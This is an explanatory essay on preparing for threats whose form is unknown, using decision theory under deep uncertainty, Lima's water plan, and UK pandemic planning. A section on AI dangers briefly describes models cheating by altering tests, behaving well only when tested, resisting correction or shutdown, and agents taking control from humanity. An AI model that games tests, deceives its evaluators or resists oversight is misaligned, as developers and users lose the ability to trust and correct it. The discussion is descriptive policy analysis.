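# What preparatory work stays useful when the shape of a future problem is unknown

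## What it means to prepare for a problem of unknown shape

Governments, companies and researchers often have to prepare for a danger before anyone knows what form it will take. Two preparations for epidemics show how much their approaches can differ.

Between 2006 and 2013, the British Department of Health bought nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu, an influenza drug, for £424 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). The stock can shorten illness if the next epidemic is influenza, but it does nothing against most other diseases.

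*The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* (2024) describes REMAP-CAP, a network of more than 300 hospitals that has compared treatments for severe pneumonia since 2016. The network can add new drugs and new forms of the disease to its comparisons while they are running. When covid-19 appeared, it already had the hospitals, contracts and statistical methods for finding out which drugs worked, though it had no cure.

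Most real preparations fall between the two, and choosing among them gets harder the less the planners know. Planners in public health, climate adaptation and computer security have long faced this problem, and people working on artificial intelligence now face it too.

### Three kinds of ignorance

People may not know when a problem will come, how large it will be, or what kind of problem it will be, and each of these unknowns calls for a different remedy.

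A town on a well-studied earthquake fault mainly doesn't know when the next earthquake will come. Similar earthquakes have happened before, and *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) observes that such experience gives people something to build on even though each event is random. The town can write a building code and hold drills, and although a long wait for the earthquake costs money, it doesn't make the code wrong.

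When the size of a future problem is uncertain, preparation needs a margin, such as a higher wall or a larger reserve, but it is hard to know how much to add. In 2011, a 14-metre tsunami hit sea walls on the Japanese coast that were designed for waves of at most 5.7 metres. Planners had chosen where to put the backup generators of nuclear power stations on the assumption that the walls would hold. Floods, earthquakes and wildfires have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve, so the worst event so far is a poor guide to the size of the next record.

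A problem has an unknown shape when we don't know what kind of problem it will be, and a safety margin does not solve this. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of mad cow disease. Nobody foresaw that a change in how farmers fed their animals would produce a new illness. A ministry could not have stockpiled extra medicine for a disease that nobody knew about yet.

### The basic terms

*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. The definition goes back to work such as the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses nearly the same words. In the technical version, the first element is the model, an account of which forces drive the future and how they interact. A couple buying a house to grow old in face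 all three problems. They cannot say what will become of the neighbourhood, they have no sound odds for illness, and they disagree on whether a garden matters more than a nearby hospital. By contrast, *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) points out that the number of car accidents in France each year is easy to calculate because there are ample records.

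*Specific preparation*, such as buying a snow shovel, helps only if one particular form of the problem arrives. *General preparation*, such as saving three months' wages, helps with many forms. This distinction follows the one ecologists draw between resilience to a named disturbance and resilience to shocks of all kinds, including novel ones. Carpenter and colleagues warn that general resilience is far more difficult to build and requires giving up something else. Generality is also a matter of degree. Tamiflu is general across many strains of influenza but specific among viruses. REMAP-CAP can test many treatments, but only on patients with severe respiratory infections, so it would be of little use in an epidemic of gut infections. Anyone who calls a preparation general should therefore be able to name the range of problems it helps with. The same applies to a *response capability*, which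 is something a government or organisation can do in a crisis, such as tracing an infection.

*Regret*, in the technical sense, is the gap in a given future between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded. Lempert and colleagues write it as a subtraction. If P(j, f) is the performance of strategy j in future f, and k runs through all the available strategies, then

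Regret(j, f) = maxₖ P(k, f) − P(j, f)

Suppose carrying an umbrella all day is as bad as losing £1, and getting soaked is as bad as losing £10. On a dry day, someone who carried the umbrella has a regret of £1. On a wet day, someone who left it at home has a regret of £9, because carrying it would still have cost £1. Two people can attach different regrets to the same act if they value the outcomes differently.

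A choice can be reasonable even if another would have turned out much better. Between 2009 and 2013, British patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu and the health service wrote off 10 million. The National Audit Office still judged that stockpiling was likely to be justified, even under more cautious estimates of how well the drug works. That judgement depends on all the futures the buyers had to consider, including a severe pandemic that did not happen.

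A *no-regret measure* has benefits that exceed its costs in every future considered. Mending a dripping tap, for example, saves money whether or not there is a drought. Hallegatte (2010) lists better building norms among such measures in climate policy, and Fankhauser and Soare (2015) recommend water efficiency for its immediate benefits. The name is slightly misleading, because another choice may still have brought a larger gain. A mended tap may save £20 in a drought year when a rainwater tank would have saved £100, which leaves a regret of £80 in the technical sense.

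A preparation is *robust* if it performs acceptably across many futures, though perhaps best in none. A traveller who can pack only one pair of shoes takes stout walking shoes, which are worse than sandals on a beach and worse than boots in snow, but usable in both. Analysts test whether a plan is robust by running it against *scenarios*, which are descriptions of possible futures, not forecasts.

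*Option value* is the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. A newcomer to a city who rents for a year may pay more each month than an owner would, but has time to learn which district suits them. Option value matters most when a decision is hard to undo and its benefits are uncertain. Guthrie (2022), in *Optimal Adaptation to Uncertain Climate Change*, describes much of the public investment that communities will make as the climate changes in these terms. Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, study waterworks designed to be altered later, so that a region need not overbuild at the start. Keeping a choice open is of little use unless someone is watching for the right time to make it. A *signpost* is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that a plan should change or its next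 step begin. The renter might decide beforehand to start looking for a house to buy once rent reaches a certain level.

*Lead time* is how long a preparation takes to become usable, and *warning time* is how long there is between a recognisable sign of the problem and serious harm. Whenever the lead time is longer than the warning time, the work has to start before the sign appears. Learning to swim takes weeks, for example, and a person who falls off a boat has only seconds, so they need to have learned beforehand. Researchers conceived the REMAP-CAP network after the 2009 influenza pandemic and began enrolling patients in 2016. If they had waited for covid-19 and taken as long, the network would have been ready only long after the first waves.

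### What planners know in advance

Pandemic planners know the general course of an epidemic. A pathogen passes from person to person, and the sickest patients reach hospital with one of a limited number of conditions. Planners also have a list of likely pathogens, but they cannot know which pathogen will come, whom it will hit hardest or whether existing drugs will work on it. The British government had ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies, ahead of coastal flooding and a major terrorist attack, according to the UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*. The pandemic of 2020 came from a coronavirus instead. Even within influenza, the doubt was large enough for the Department of Health to buy a second antiviral, Relenza, in case a new strain resisted Tamiflu.

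Climate planners have an advantage over the others because they know the direction of change, which is warming. But *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) explains that scientists can project the global average temperature far more accurately than the heaviest rainfall in a particular river basin. An engineer needs the rainfall projection to size a drain or a dam. Hallegatte and colleagues report that for Ghana late in this century, one climate model projects 20% more rain and another 30% less. Over India, half the models project an increase and half a decrease, so their average shows no change, which hardly any of them projects. Even when models agree, they may be wrong, because they share methods and can share mistakes. The sea-level estimates in the IPCC's 2007 report all misrepresented the movement of ice, so their range of possible outcomes was too narrow.

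Security engineers know their own systems in detail, and they know the common kinds of weakness, such as memory errors, stolen passwords and outdated software. They can also be sure that someone will attack. They don't know which flaw an attacker will find, and past attacks are an unreliable guide because attackers plan around defences. Natural hazards involve no such planning. Rain falls regardless of where a dam is weakest, and a virus becomes resistant to a drug through mutation and selection. In security, when a defence works, attackers look for another way in, so engineers cannot treat the frequency of last year's attacks as the odds for next year's.

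### The candidate dangers from AI

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples and feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards what developers can measure, and a model can learn to score well in ways they did not want.

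*AI governance* covers the laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements through which people decide how to build and use AI. One of its tools is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated safety measure once a stated *AI capability* (something an AI model can do) or sign of danger appears. Other tools don't exist yet, and more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to create ways to manage the speed of AI development (listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

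A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system or institution goes wrong. The main candidates for AI are these:

- Unintended goals and cheating: a model pursues an aim that its developers never meant to give it, or earns a good score by a trick, such as altering the test that its program should pass.
- Loss of human control: AI systems become able to resist correction or shutdown.
- Misuse: someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
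- Concentration of power: a company, a government or a handful of people use AI to gain power that nobody else can check.

Loss of control is the most speculative of these and has the most elaborate literature. For example, Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* summarizes the report *AI 2027* as culminating in superhuman agents capable of taking control from humanity.

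A remedy for one of these dangers can be useless against another, or make it worse. If alignment researchers got every model to do exactly what its user asked, the models would stop cheating, but a would-be poisoner would have a more dependable assistant unless developers had also trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted organisations would make misuse harder but give those organisations more power. When the budget is fixed and people disagree about which danger is most pressing, choosing between specific and general preparation is a practical problem.

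Like climate planners, people who work on AI know the direction of change, since AI capabilities keep growing. They may also face an adaptive opponent, either a human attacker or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Unlike pandemic planners, they don't have a long record of past disasters from which to list likely threats.

### What forecasting can and cannot settle

Better forecasts may not remove the need to prepare for problems of unknown shape. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on October 24, 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress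 than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

Some forecasts have missed by a wide margin. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. A safety project that needed two years and began at the time of the survey would not have been ready by then.

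Some forecasts have been accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close to the actual result on most of the benchmarks it examined, including FrontierMath. The exception was Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low, which is a problem for anyone preparing for misuse because Cybench tests hacking skill.

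The problem remains even when forecasters are skilled. Specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots, but the margin was not statistically significant. Yet Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly". In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

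The questions that Todd scored concern pace and scale, such as what benchmark score or revenue will be reached by a given date. The answers help predict when a problem might come and, to some extent, how large it might be, but even perfect answers wouldn't show what kind of problem to expect. A model that solves 94% of a set of mathematics problems might be obedient, deceitful or in the hands of a criminal, with the same score in each case. Forecasters can put odds on a danger once someone has described it well enough to write a question about it, but nobody had done that for mad cow disease.

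Planners also need to forecast what would happen if they took a particular step, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters at this task, but expected them to improve gradually.

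## How to compare preparations without knowing which future will come

Planners who cannot say which future will come can still work out how each preparation would do in many different ones. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. State the goal, and how to tell whether a preparation has met it.
2. List futures that differ in ways that matter to the goal.
3. List the preparations, including doing nothing.
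4. Score every preparation in every future.
5. Find the futures in which each preparation fails, and what those futures have in common.
6. Revise the preparations or the list of futures, and score again.

Most theoretical writing on decisions is about how to choose once the options have been scored. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision theory normally starts from a finished table, with a row for each possible act and a column for each state of the world, and offers limited advice on how to draw up the table. If the table omits the best preparation or the most dangerous future, no rule for choosing can correct for the omission.

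### Listing the futures

A common way to list futures is to pick a few things that planners are unsure about, called dimensions, and combine their possible values. Suppose a village has one road out, and its council doesn't know whether the next disaster will be a flood or a wildfire, or whether the road will stay open. These two dimensions, with two values each, give four futures. Three dimensions with three values each would give 27, and five would give 243, so the council has to use only a few dimensions or use a computer.

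Crossing dimensions reveals combinations people might not have thought of, such as a wildfire with the road closed. It also lets outsiders see what is missing. Anyone who reads the village's two dimensions will notice that the list leaves out epidemics.

A list that planners compile case by case is easier to skew. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, drew up 15 scenarios for national emergency planning. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, 12 were terrorist attacks and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, as well as industrial and transport accidents. It considered the response to such events already well developed or covered by one of the 15 scenarios.

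Some state and local officials and emergency experts told GAO that the list did not seem to be based on any assessment of risk. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it meant the scenarios to cover the range of tasks responders might have to perform, and had never meant to rank them by risk. The *National Planning Scenarios* also acknowledges that a minimal list inevitably omits some hazards, and allows local bodies to write their own scenarios.

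The department's defence is partly right. Its staff used the scenarios to list more than 1,600 tasks, picked out about 300 critical ones, and grouped these into 36 response capabilities. GAO found that 30 of the 36, including search and rescue, were useful for natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorism. A lopsided set of scenarios can therefore still lead to general preparations if planners use it only to work out what responders would need to do. It would be a poor basis for judging purchases by the number of scenarios in which they help. Four of the 15 scenarios were chemical attacks, so a chemical detector might have counted as useful four times and a flood barrier only once, for the hurricane.

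Beyond the scenarios, laws and presidential orders also required the department to give terrorism special weight, and most of its grants to local responders had the same emphasis. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) argues that this shift weakened the country's defences against natural and technological hazards, and against future attacks too. Local officials whom GAO interviewed tried to work around the problem by buying equipment they could use in both terrorist attacks and other emergencies.

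### Scoring three preparations

The village council is considering three preparations. The first is a rescue boat, which costs £10,000 and is useful only if a flood closes the road, since otherwise people can drive out. The second is a trained crew of residents, who can help in any of the four futures. The third is a register of volunteers from the surrounding area, which costs £2,000. The volunteers have cars and small boats, but they could not get through if a fire closed the road. The table gives invented net benefits (benefits minus costs) in thousands of pounds.

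| Preparation | Flood, road closed | Flood, road open | Fire, road open | Fire, road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue boat (specific) | 90 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Trained crew (general) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Volunteer register (cheap option) | 23 | 23 | 23 | −2 |

The *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, is to choose the option with the highest worst result. The lowest numbers in each row are −10 for the boat, 30 for the crew and −2 for the register, so the village would choose the crew. The rule suits a village that could not recover from a bad result. However, it is based only on the worst results, so the village would still choose the crew if the boat were worth £9 million in a flood.

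The *minimax regret rule* picks the preparation whose largest regret is smallest. The best yields in the four columns are 90, 30, 30 and 30, and subtracting each preparation's yields from these gives its regrets:

| Preparation | Flood, road closed | Flood, road open | Fire, road open | Fire, road closed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue boat | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Trained crew | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
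| Volunteer register | 67 | 7 | 7 | 32 | 67 |

Under minimax regret, the council chooses the boat, because in a flood a village without one would do much worse than it could have done with one. Both rules are cautious, but the council uses the worst-case rule to avoid ending up badly off and minimax regret to avoid missing a much better outcome.

*Expected value* is the average result, weighted by how probable each future is. Let p be the probability of a flood that closes the road. The boat yields 90 in that future and −10 in all the others, so its expected value is

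90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10

The crew yields 30 whatever happens. The boat is better only if 100p − 10 is more than 30, so p must be above 40%. A council can use this threshold even if its members cannot agree on p. If one member puts p at 5% and another at 25%, both should still vote for the crew.

A council with no idea of the probabilities might treat all four futures as equally likely. The boat is then worth 15 on average, the register 16.75 and the crew 30. But these averages depend on how the council divides up the futures. If it splits the flood that closes the road into three futures, one each for a road blocked by mud, water or fallen trees, there are six futures and the boat pays off in three of them. The boat's average rises to 40 and it beats the crew, although nothing in the valley has changed. Splitting futures this way doesn't affect the worst-case and regret rules, but a single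 far-fetched future can decide their result.

The register does worse than the crew in every future, so none of these rules would pick it if the village can afford the crew. It could still make sense for a village that has only £2,000, or as a first step towards a crew. A table of one-off choices leaves out the council's later options, which are the main attraction of staged investment.

### Robust Decision Making

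Three preparations can be compared along two dimensions by hand, but a city's water supply or a country's climate policy depends on dozens of uncertain quantities. Traditional scenario planning deals with this by using two or three detailed stories about the future. Around 2000, Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed Robust Decision Making, a method that uses computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions.

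In an early application of the method, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technology. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) uses this study as its main example.

*Framing the decision.* Analysts and decision-makers list four things: the uncertainties outside their control, the actions they could take, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect these. The relationships are usually represented in a computer model. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of both. Their model simulated many energy users with different preferences, whose choices affected the economy and one another.

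*Running the model.* The computer calculates how each strategy performs in each future. Robalino and Lempert used data and theory to set a plausible range for every uncertain number in the model. The ranges allowed far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest.

In a step called scenario discovery, analysts use statistical algorithms to look for a short description of the futures in which a strategy misses its goal, such as "demand grows by more than a fifth and rainfall drops". They therefore arrive at their scenarios at the end of the work, from the weaknesses of a particular plan.

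Helgeson explains the advantage of working in this order with an example from Boston's reservoirs. Brown and colleagues (2012) took the existing system as the plan and set a goal of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause it to miss that goal. This divides all future climates into two groups, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then only have to judge the odds of these two groups, which is much easier than forecasting the region's climate in detail. However, "Too Dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disastrous one, and the dividing line may be the wrong one for judging a different plan.

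*Comparing the trade-offs.* Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was best as two probabilities varied. One was the probability that climate change would do great damage. The other was the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions, for example because users learn about new technology from one another. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. The map serves the same purpose as the village's 40% line, but for two probabilities instead of one.

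The analysts then revise, looking for strategies that avoid the failures they have found. These strategies often combine early action with signposts and later steps. The analysts also search the full range of the model for futures that would overturn their conclusion, and start again if they find any.

The method leaves the final choice to people, and its developers present it mainly as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. Some researchers are applying it to AI. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for people who work on AI governance, proposes using simulation models to find robust policies. A 2026 pilot rates government responses to AI crises.

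### Lima's water plan

Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) applied the method to Lima in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, a study for the World Bank. The city has nearly 10 million people and gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year, so it depends on rivers that rise in the mountains. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had planned 12 large projects up to 2040, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, and was considering two more. Together, the 14 would cost $2.7 billion. SEDAPAL had based the plan on one demand forecast and the rivers' past flow.

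The goal was to meet at least 90% of demand 90% of the time, measured month by month. The team crossed three dimensions to get its futures:

- Demand in 2040 ranged from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres a year. It was 855 million at the time, and SEDAPAL's forecast was 1,125 million.
- River flow ranged from 60% below the historical level to 90% above it. The team took these limits from the rainfall projections of 15 climate models, because nobody had yet made detailed projections for Lima's rivers.
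- Three of the projects might or might not be feasible. Two needed the cooperation of other authorities, and the third would bring water from the Amazon region, which was controversial.

The team sampled 300 combinations of demand and flow and considered each with and without the three difficult projects, for 600 cases in all. It acknowledges that 300 was arbitrary, but the sample was dense enough to show where plans began to fail.

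The existing system only just met the goal under current conditions, and without new projects it would fail once demand passed about 920 million cubic metres. Building every project would meet the goal in many more futures, but not if demand far exceeded the forecast or the rivers shrank a lot.

The team then looked for cheaper combinations of projects. More than 16,000 combinations were possible, so an optimisation program proposed candidates for each budget and the team tested the most promising in the full water model. Ten projects costing $1.83 billion met the goal in every future in which a $2.48 billion package did. Six projects costing $1.24 billion were enough if demand matched the forecast and the rivers flowed as before. One planned reservoir reduced the city's supply in dry futures because it held back water that another project could have delivered immediately.

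Feasibility mattered more than money. Without two of the difficult projects, the city could meet the goal only if demand stayed below the forecast or the rivers rose considerably. In that case, spending more than $1.24 billion on the remaining projects helped in only one of the 300 futures. Kalra and colleagues therefore advised SEDAPAL to start early on removing the obstacles to those two projects.

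They also recommended building three projects immediately, at a cost of $794 million, because these appeared in the best package for every set of conditions. SEDAPAL would choose the rest later, depending on feasibility, demand and river flow. The study calls the three projects "no-regret", but its test shows only that they belong in any good selection from the 14, not that their benefits exceed their costs in every future.

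This matters because the list of preparations was incomplete. SEDAPAL wanted the study to concentrate on the projects in its plan, so the team did not score measures to reduce demand or waste. But Kalra and colleagues say that such measures might be more cost-effective than some of the projects, and they recommend them for the futures in which every package fails. One reservoir and treatment scheme accounts for $767 million of the $794 million that they advised SEDAPAL to spend first. If fixing leaks could supply the same water for less money, that scheme might not be a no-regret measure.

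The study reports that it helped SEDAPAL save money, postpone less urgent projects and win the support of regulators. Whether the strategy keeps Lima supplied will only become clear as 2040 approaches. The World Bank's later study, *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), used similar methods to test the utility's drought plan and, unlike the first, considered options other than increasing supply.

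### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

Many users of these methods recommend *robust satisficing*, choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of futures. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. If the village council sets the standard at £20,000, the crew meets it in four futures, the register in three and the boat in one. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good way to choose.

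Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a norm, which tells us what makes a choice rational, or a rule of thumb that tends to work. It lacks the track record a rule of thumb needs, because people have used methods based on it mainly for policies whose effects will take decades to appear, and studies of these methods have looked at how planners use and perceive them. Evidence that traditional forecasting does badly under deep uncertainty doesn't show that robust satisficing does better than other alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that if the rule is appealing, it must be mostly for reasons of principle. The missing track record is less of a problem for decisions with quick results. For example, a water utility that faces a drought every few years could compare how well different methods work.

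The main alternative is expected value. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximise expected value. The usual objection is that the best policy under one guess may be terrible under another that fits the evidence equally well. Suppose the village council's best guess is a 45% chance of a flood that closes the road. The boat then has an expected value of 35, slightly above the crew's 30. If the chance is really 10%, the boat's expected value falls to 0 while the crew's is still 30, so the council has risked losing 30 to gain 5.

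Defenders of expected value have a good answer to this. If the council thinks 45% and 10% are equally plausible, its overall probability is 27.5%. At that probability the boat is worth 17.5, and expected value already favours the crew. On this view, the mistake was to ignore the doubt about the first guess, and no new rule is needed.

They can also argue that robust satisficing relies on unstated probabilities. To say that a plan works in "most" futures, someone has to decide how much each future counts, and counting them equally looks much like calling them equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed an influential measure of robustness in 1972, made the same point. Their measure gives the same ranking as equal probabilities would if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0.

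One way to avoid this is to count probability assignments instead of futures. In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed choosing the option with the highest expected value under the largest share of all possible assignments. In the village, the crew would have the highest expected value under about 78% of them and the boat under 22%. But the statistician Leonard Savage had already objected to assigning probabilities to probabilities. Anyone who weights all the assignments equally has, on average, given each of the four futures a probability of 25%, and so has precise probabilities after all.

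Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to the charge of hidden probabilities. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the right response is an equally vague opinion, which we can represent by a set of probability assignments. No single member of the set is the true one, so weighing the members against each other is not the same as saying how likely each is to be correct. The reply does not help someone who counts futures directly, as most users of Robust Decision Making do, because exactly one of those futures will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge harder to answer in that case.

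In practice, planners can do without much of the counting. They can say that the boat is better only above 40%, or describe the conditions under which Lima runs short, without relying on hidden probabilities. Someone still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about, and that judgement is at least a rough probability.

A separate dispute concerns what "good enough" should mean. Lempert and colleagues usually define it as low regret, partly so that today's planners will not look foolish later. But an option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the village adds a fourth preparation, a large water tank, which yields 90 in a fire with the road closed and −10 otherwise. The boat's largest regret rises from 40 to 100, because in such a fire the village would have been better off with the tank. The crew's largest regret stays at 60. Under the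 minimax regret rule, the village would now choose the crew over the boat, although the yields of both are unchanged.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to vote-splitting. If 60% of voters prefer a mixed climate policy to a pure tax, the mixed policy wins. If the ballot instead offers two versions of the mixed policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Letting people vote for every option they find acceptable avoids this, as long as their judgment of each option does not depend on the others. They therefore prefer a fixed standard to regret. They add that a fixed standard makes more sense for catastrophes, because an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

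However, someone has to choose the fixed standard, and that choice can decide which preparation ranks higher. If the standard were £50,000 instead of £20,000, the boat would be good enough in one of the village's futures, and the crew would not be good enough in any. Mogensen and Thorstad leave the question open, and note that voting methods without a fixed standard might do even better.

### Does general capacity do good?

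All these rules assume that planners can tell whether a result is good. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, examines one reason to doubt this, which is that we can't predict most of an act's consequences when we choose it. She distinguishes simple from complex cases. In a simple case, such as holding a door for a stranger, the act changes the timing of the stranger's day and might eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant or of a great doctor. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so Greaves argues that we can ignore both. In complex cases, we have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad, and they don't match up neatly enough to cancel out.

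General preparations can easily be complex cases, because a tool with many uses has bad uses too. A government that can trace an infected person's contacts within hours could save many lives in an epidemic, and could also trace a dissident's contacts. Training more virologists should speed up the search for treatments, but it also increases the number of people who know how to make a virus more dangerous. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh these effects over a century.

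Some philosophers think the problem is worse than this. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that simple cases cannot be cleanly separated from complex ones, so the problem affects both. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, describes a version that does not depend on vague probabilities, so insisting on precise ones may not solve it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, and concludes that people who want to do the most good for everyone cannot say which of two strategies is better overall.

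Critics find DiGiovanni's conclusion hard to believe when they apply it to the most modest preparations. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that learning more, and building capacity in ways that have few side effects, should help with almost any goal. This appeals to intuition and does not identify the false step in DiGiovanni's argument. It also covers only some general preparations, because a reserve fund may have few side effects but a national system for tracing infections has many.

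Another reply is that the argument applies only to impartial altruists. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* explains that an impartial altruist cares about every morally relevant consequence, however distant. Most organisations that prepare for disasters have narrower duties. SEDAPAL has to supply Lima with water, and it can compare reservoirs without estimating their effect on the year 3000. An online summary of DiGiovanni's argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, likewise says that the argument is about impartial altruism and does not show that nothing we do matters. The reply works for a water utility but helps less for people who choose preparations for the sake of humanity's long-term future, because they care about distant consequences.

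Planners should test general preparations for harm as well as usefulness. For example, a government considering a tracing system should examine a future in which a later government abuses it. The current government can then compare different versions of the system, such as one that deletes its records after a month.

### Futures that nobody has listed

A computer can fill in the gaps between futures, but only along the dimensions people have given it. If the Lima team had run 300,000 futures instead of 300, they would still have varied only demand, river flow and project feasibility. None would have included an earthquake that destroys a tunnel. Kalra and colleagues mention that pollution could also reduce the supply of drinking water, but leave it for later work. The search for counterexamples in Robust Decision Making has the same limit, because it covers only the numbers in the model.

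One argument for choosing a plan that does well in many known futures is that it will probably do well in unknown ones too. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but say they are not sure whether to endorse it. It has some force when the known futures are very different from one another. For example, a crew that can handle both floods and fires has probably learned to communicate, give first aid and move people quickly, which would be useful in many other emergencies. But the known futures may all share an assumption that nobody has noticed, and the plan could fail in a future where that assumption is false.

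In all four of the village's original futures, people can safely gather. In an epidemic, a crew that goes from house to house might spread the infection. Suppose the crew's net benefit would then be −50, the boat's would again be −10, and the register's would be 5 because its volunteers could leave food on doorsteps. Across all five futures, the lowest net benefits are now −10 for the boat, −50 for the crew and −2 for the register. The register is therefore the best choice under the worst-case rule, although it was worse than the crew in all four original futures.

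Planners can look for such gaps deliberately. In assumption-based planning, an older RAND method, they identify the assumptions that would cause a plan to fail if they were false. Lempert and colleagues also encourage participants to add new futures and strategies as the work goes on, since nobody can know at the start which factors will matter. A nurse would probably have thought of the epidemic sooner than the council's flood engineer. These habits improve the list, but they don't provide an estimate of how likely the next disaster is to be missing from it.

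## Preparing for a family of threats, as in pandemic science

In 2019, Britain was considered one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic, but its government had prepared for influenza, and ministers dropped the plan almost as soon as covid-19 arrived. Some scientists had prepared for a wider range of threats. Vaccine researchers had studied coronaviruses as a family, and intensive care doctors had set up a clinical trial that could be extended to a previously unknown disease. Both groups had useful results within a year.

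### A plan for one disease

Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which reported on the country's preparations in July 2024. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, found five major flaws in how officials had assessed the risk of a pandemic:

- They relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic.
- They planned for the illness and deaths a disease would cause, and gave little thought to stopping its spread.
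- They underestimated how one emergency can set off others, and how the response can do damage of its own.
- They overlooked long-term risks and the people whom poverty or poor health made most vulnerable.
- They did not connect the assessment to the equipment, skills and laboratories that a response would need.

The assessment was narrow because nobody drew up a scenario in which a virus other than influenza caused a pandemic. In 2019, officials put the worst case for pandemic influenza at 32.8 million people ill and 820,000 dead, and the worst case for any other new infection at 2,000 ill and 200 dead. They took the smaller figures from SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 before health workers contained it. By June 2023, more than 225,000 people in the UK had died with covid-19.

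The UK's only pandemic-scale plan was the Department of Health's influenza strategy of 2011. The planners assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread through the country whatever anyone did. They also assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that, without an effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths. The planners aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. They expected to advise people on hygiene and staying at home when ill, and to use legal compulsion only as a last resort.

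Officials believed they could adapt this plan to other respiratory diseases. Instead they abandoned it, and the government improvised a lockdown that it had no guidelines for and that nobody had rehearsed. In 2016 officials had held an exercise on MERS, another coronavirus disease, and a much larger one on influenza. But none of the four nations had ever run an exercise on an epidemic of a new disease other than influenza, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or compulsory social distancing.

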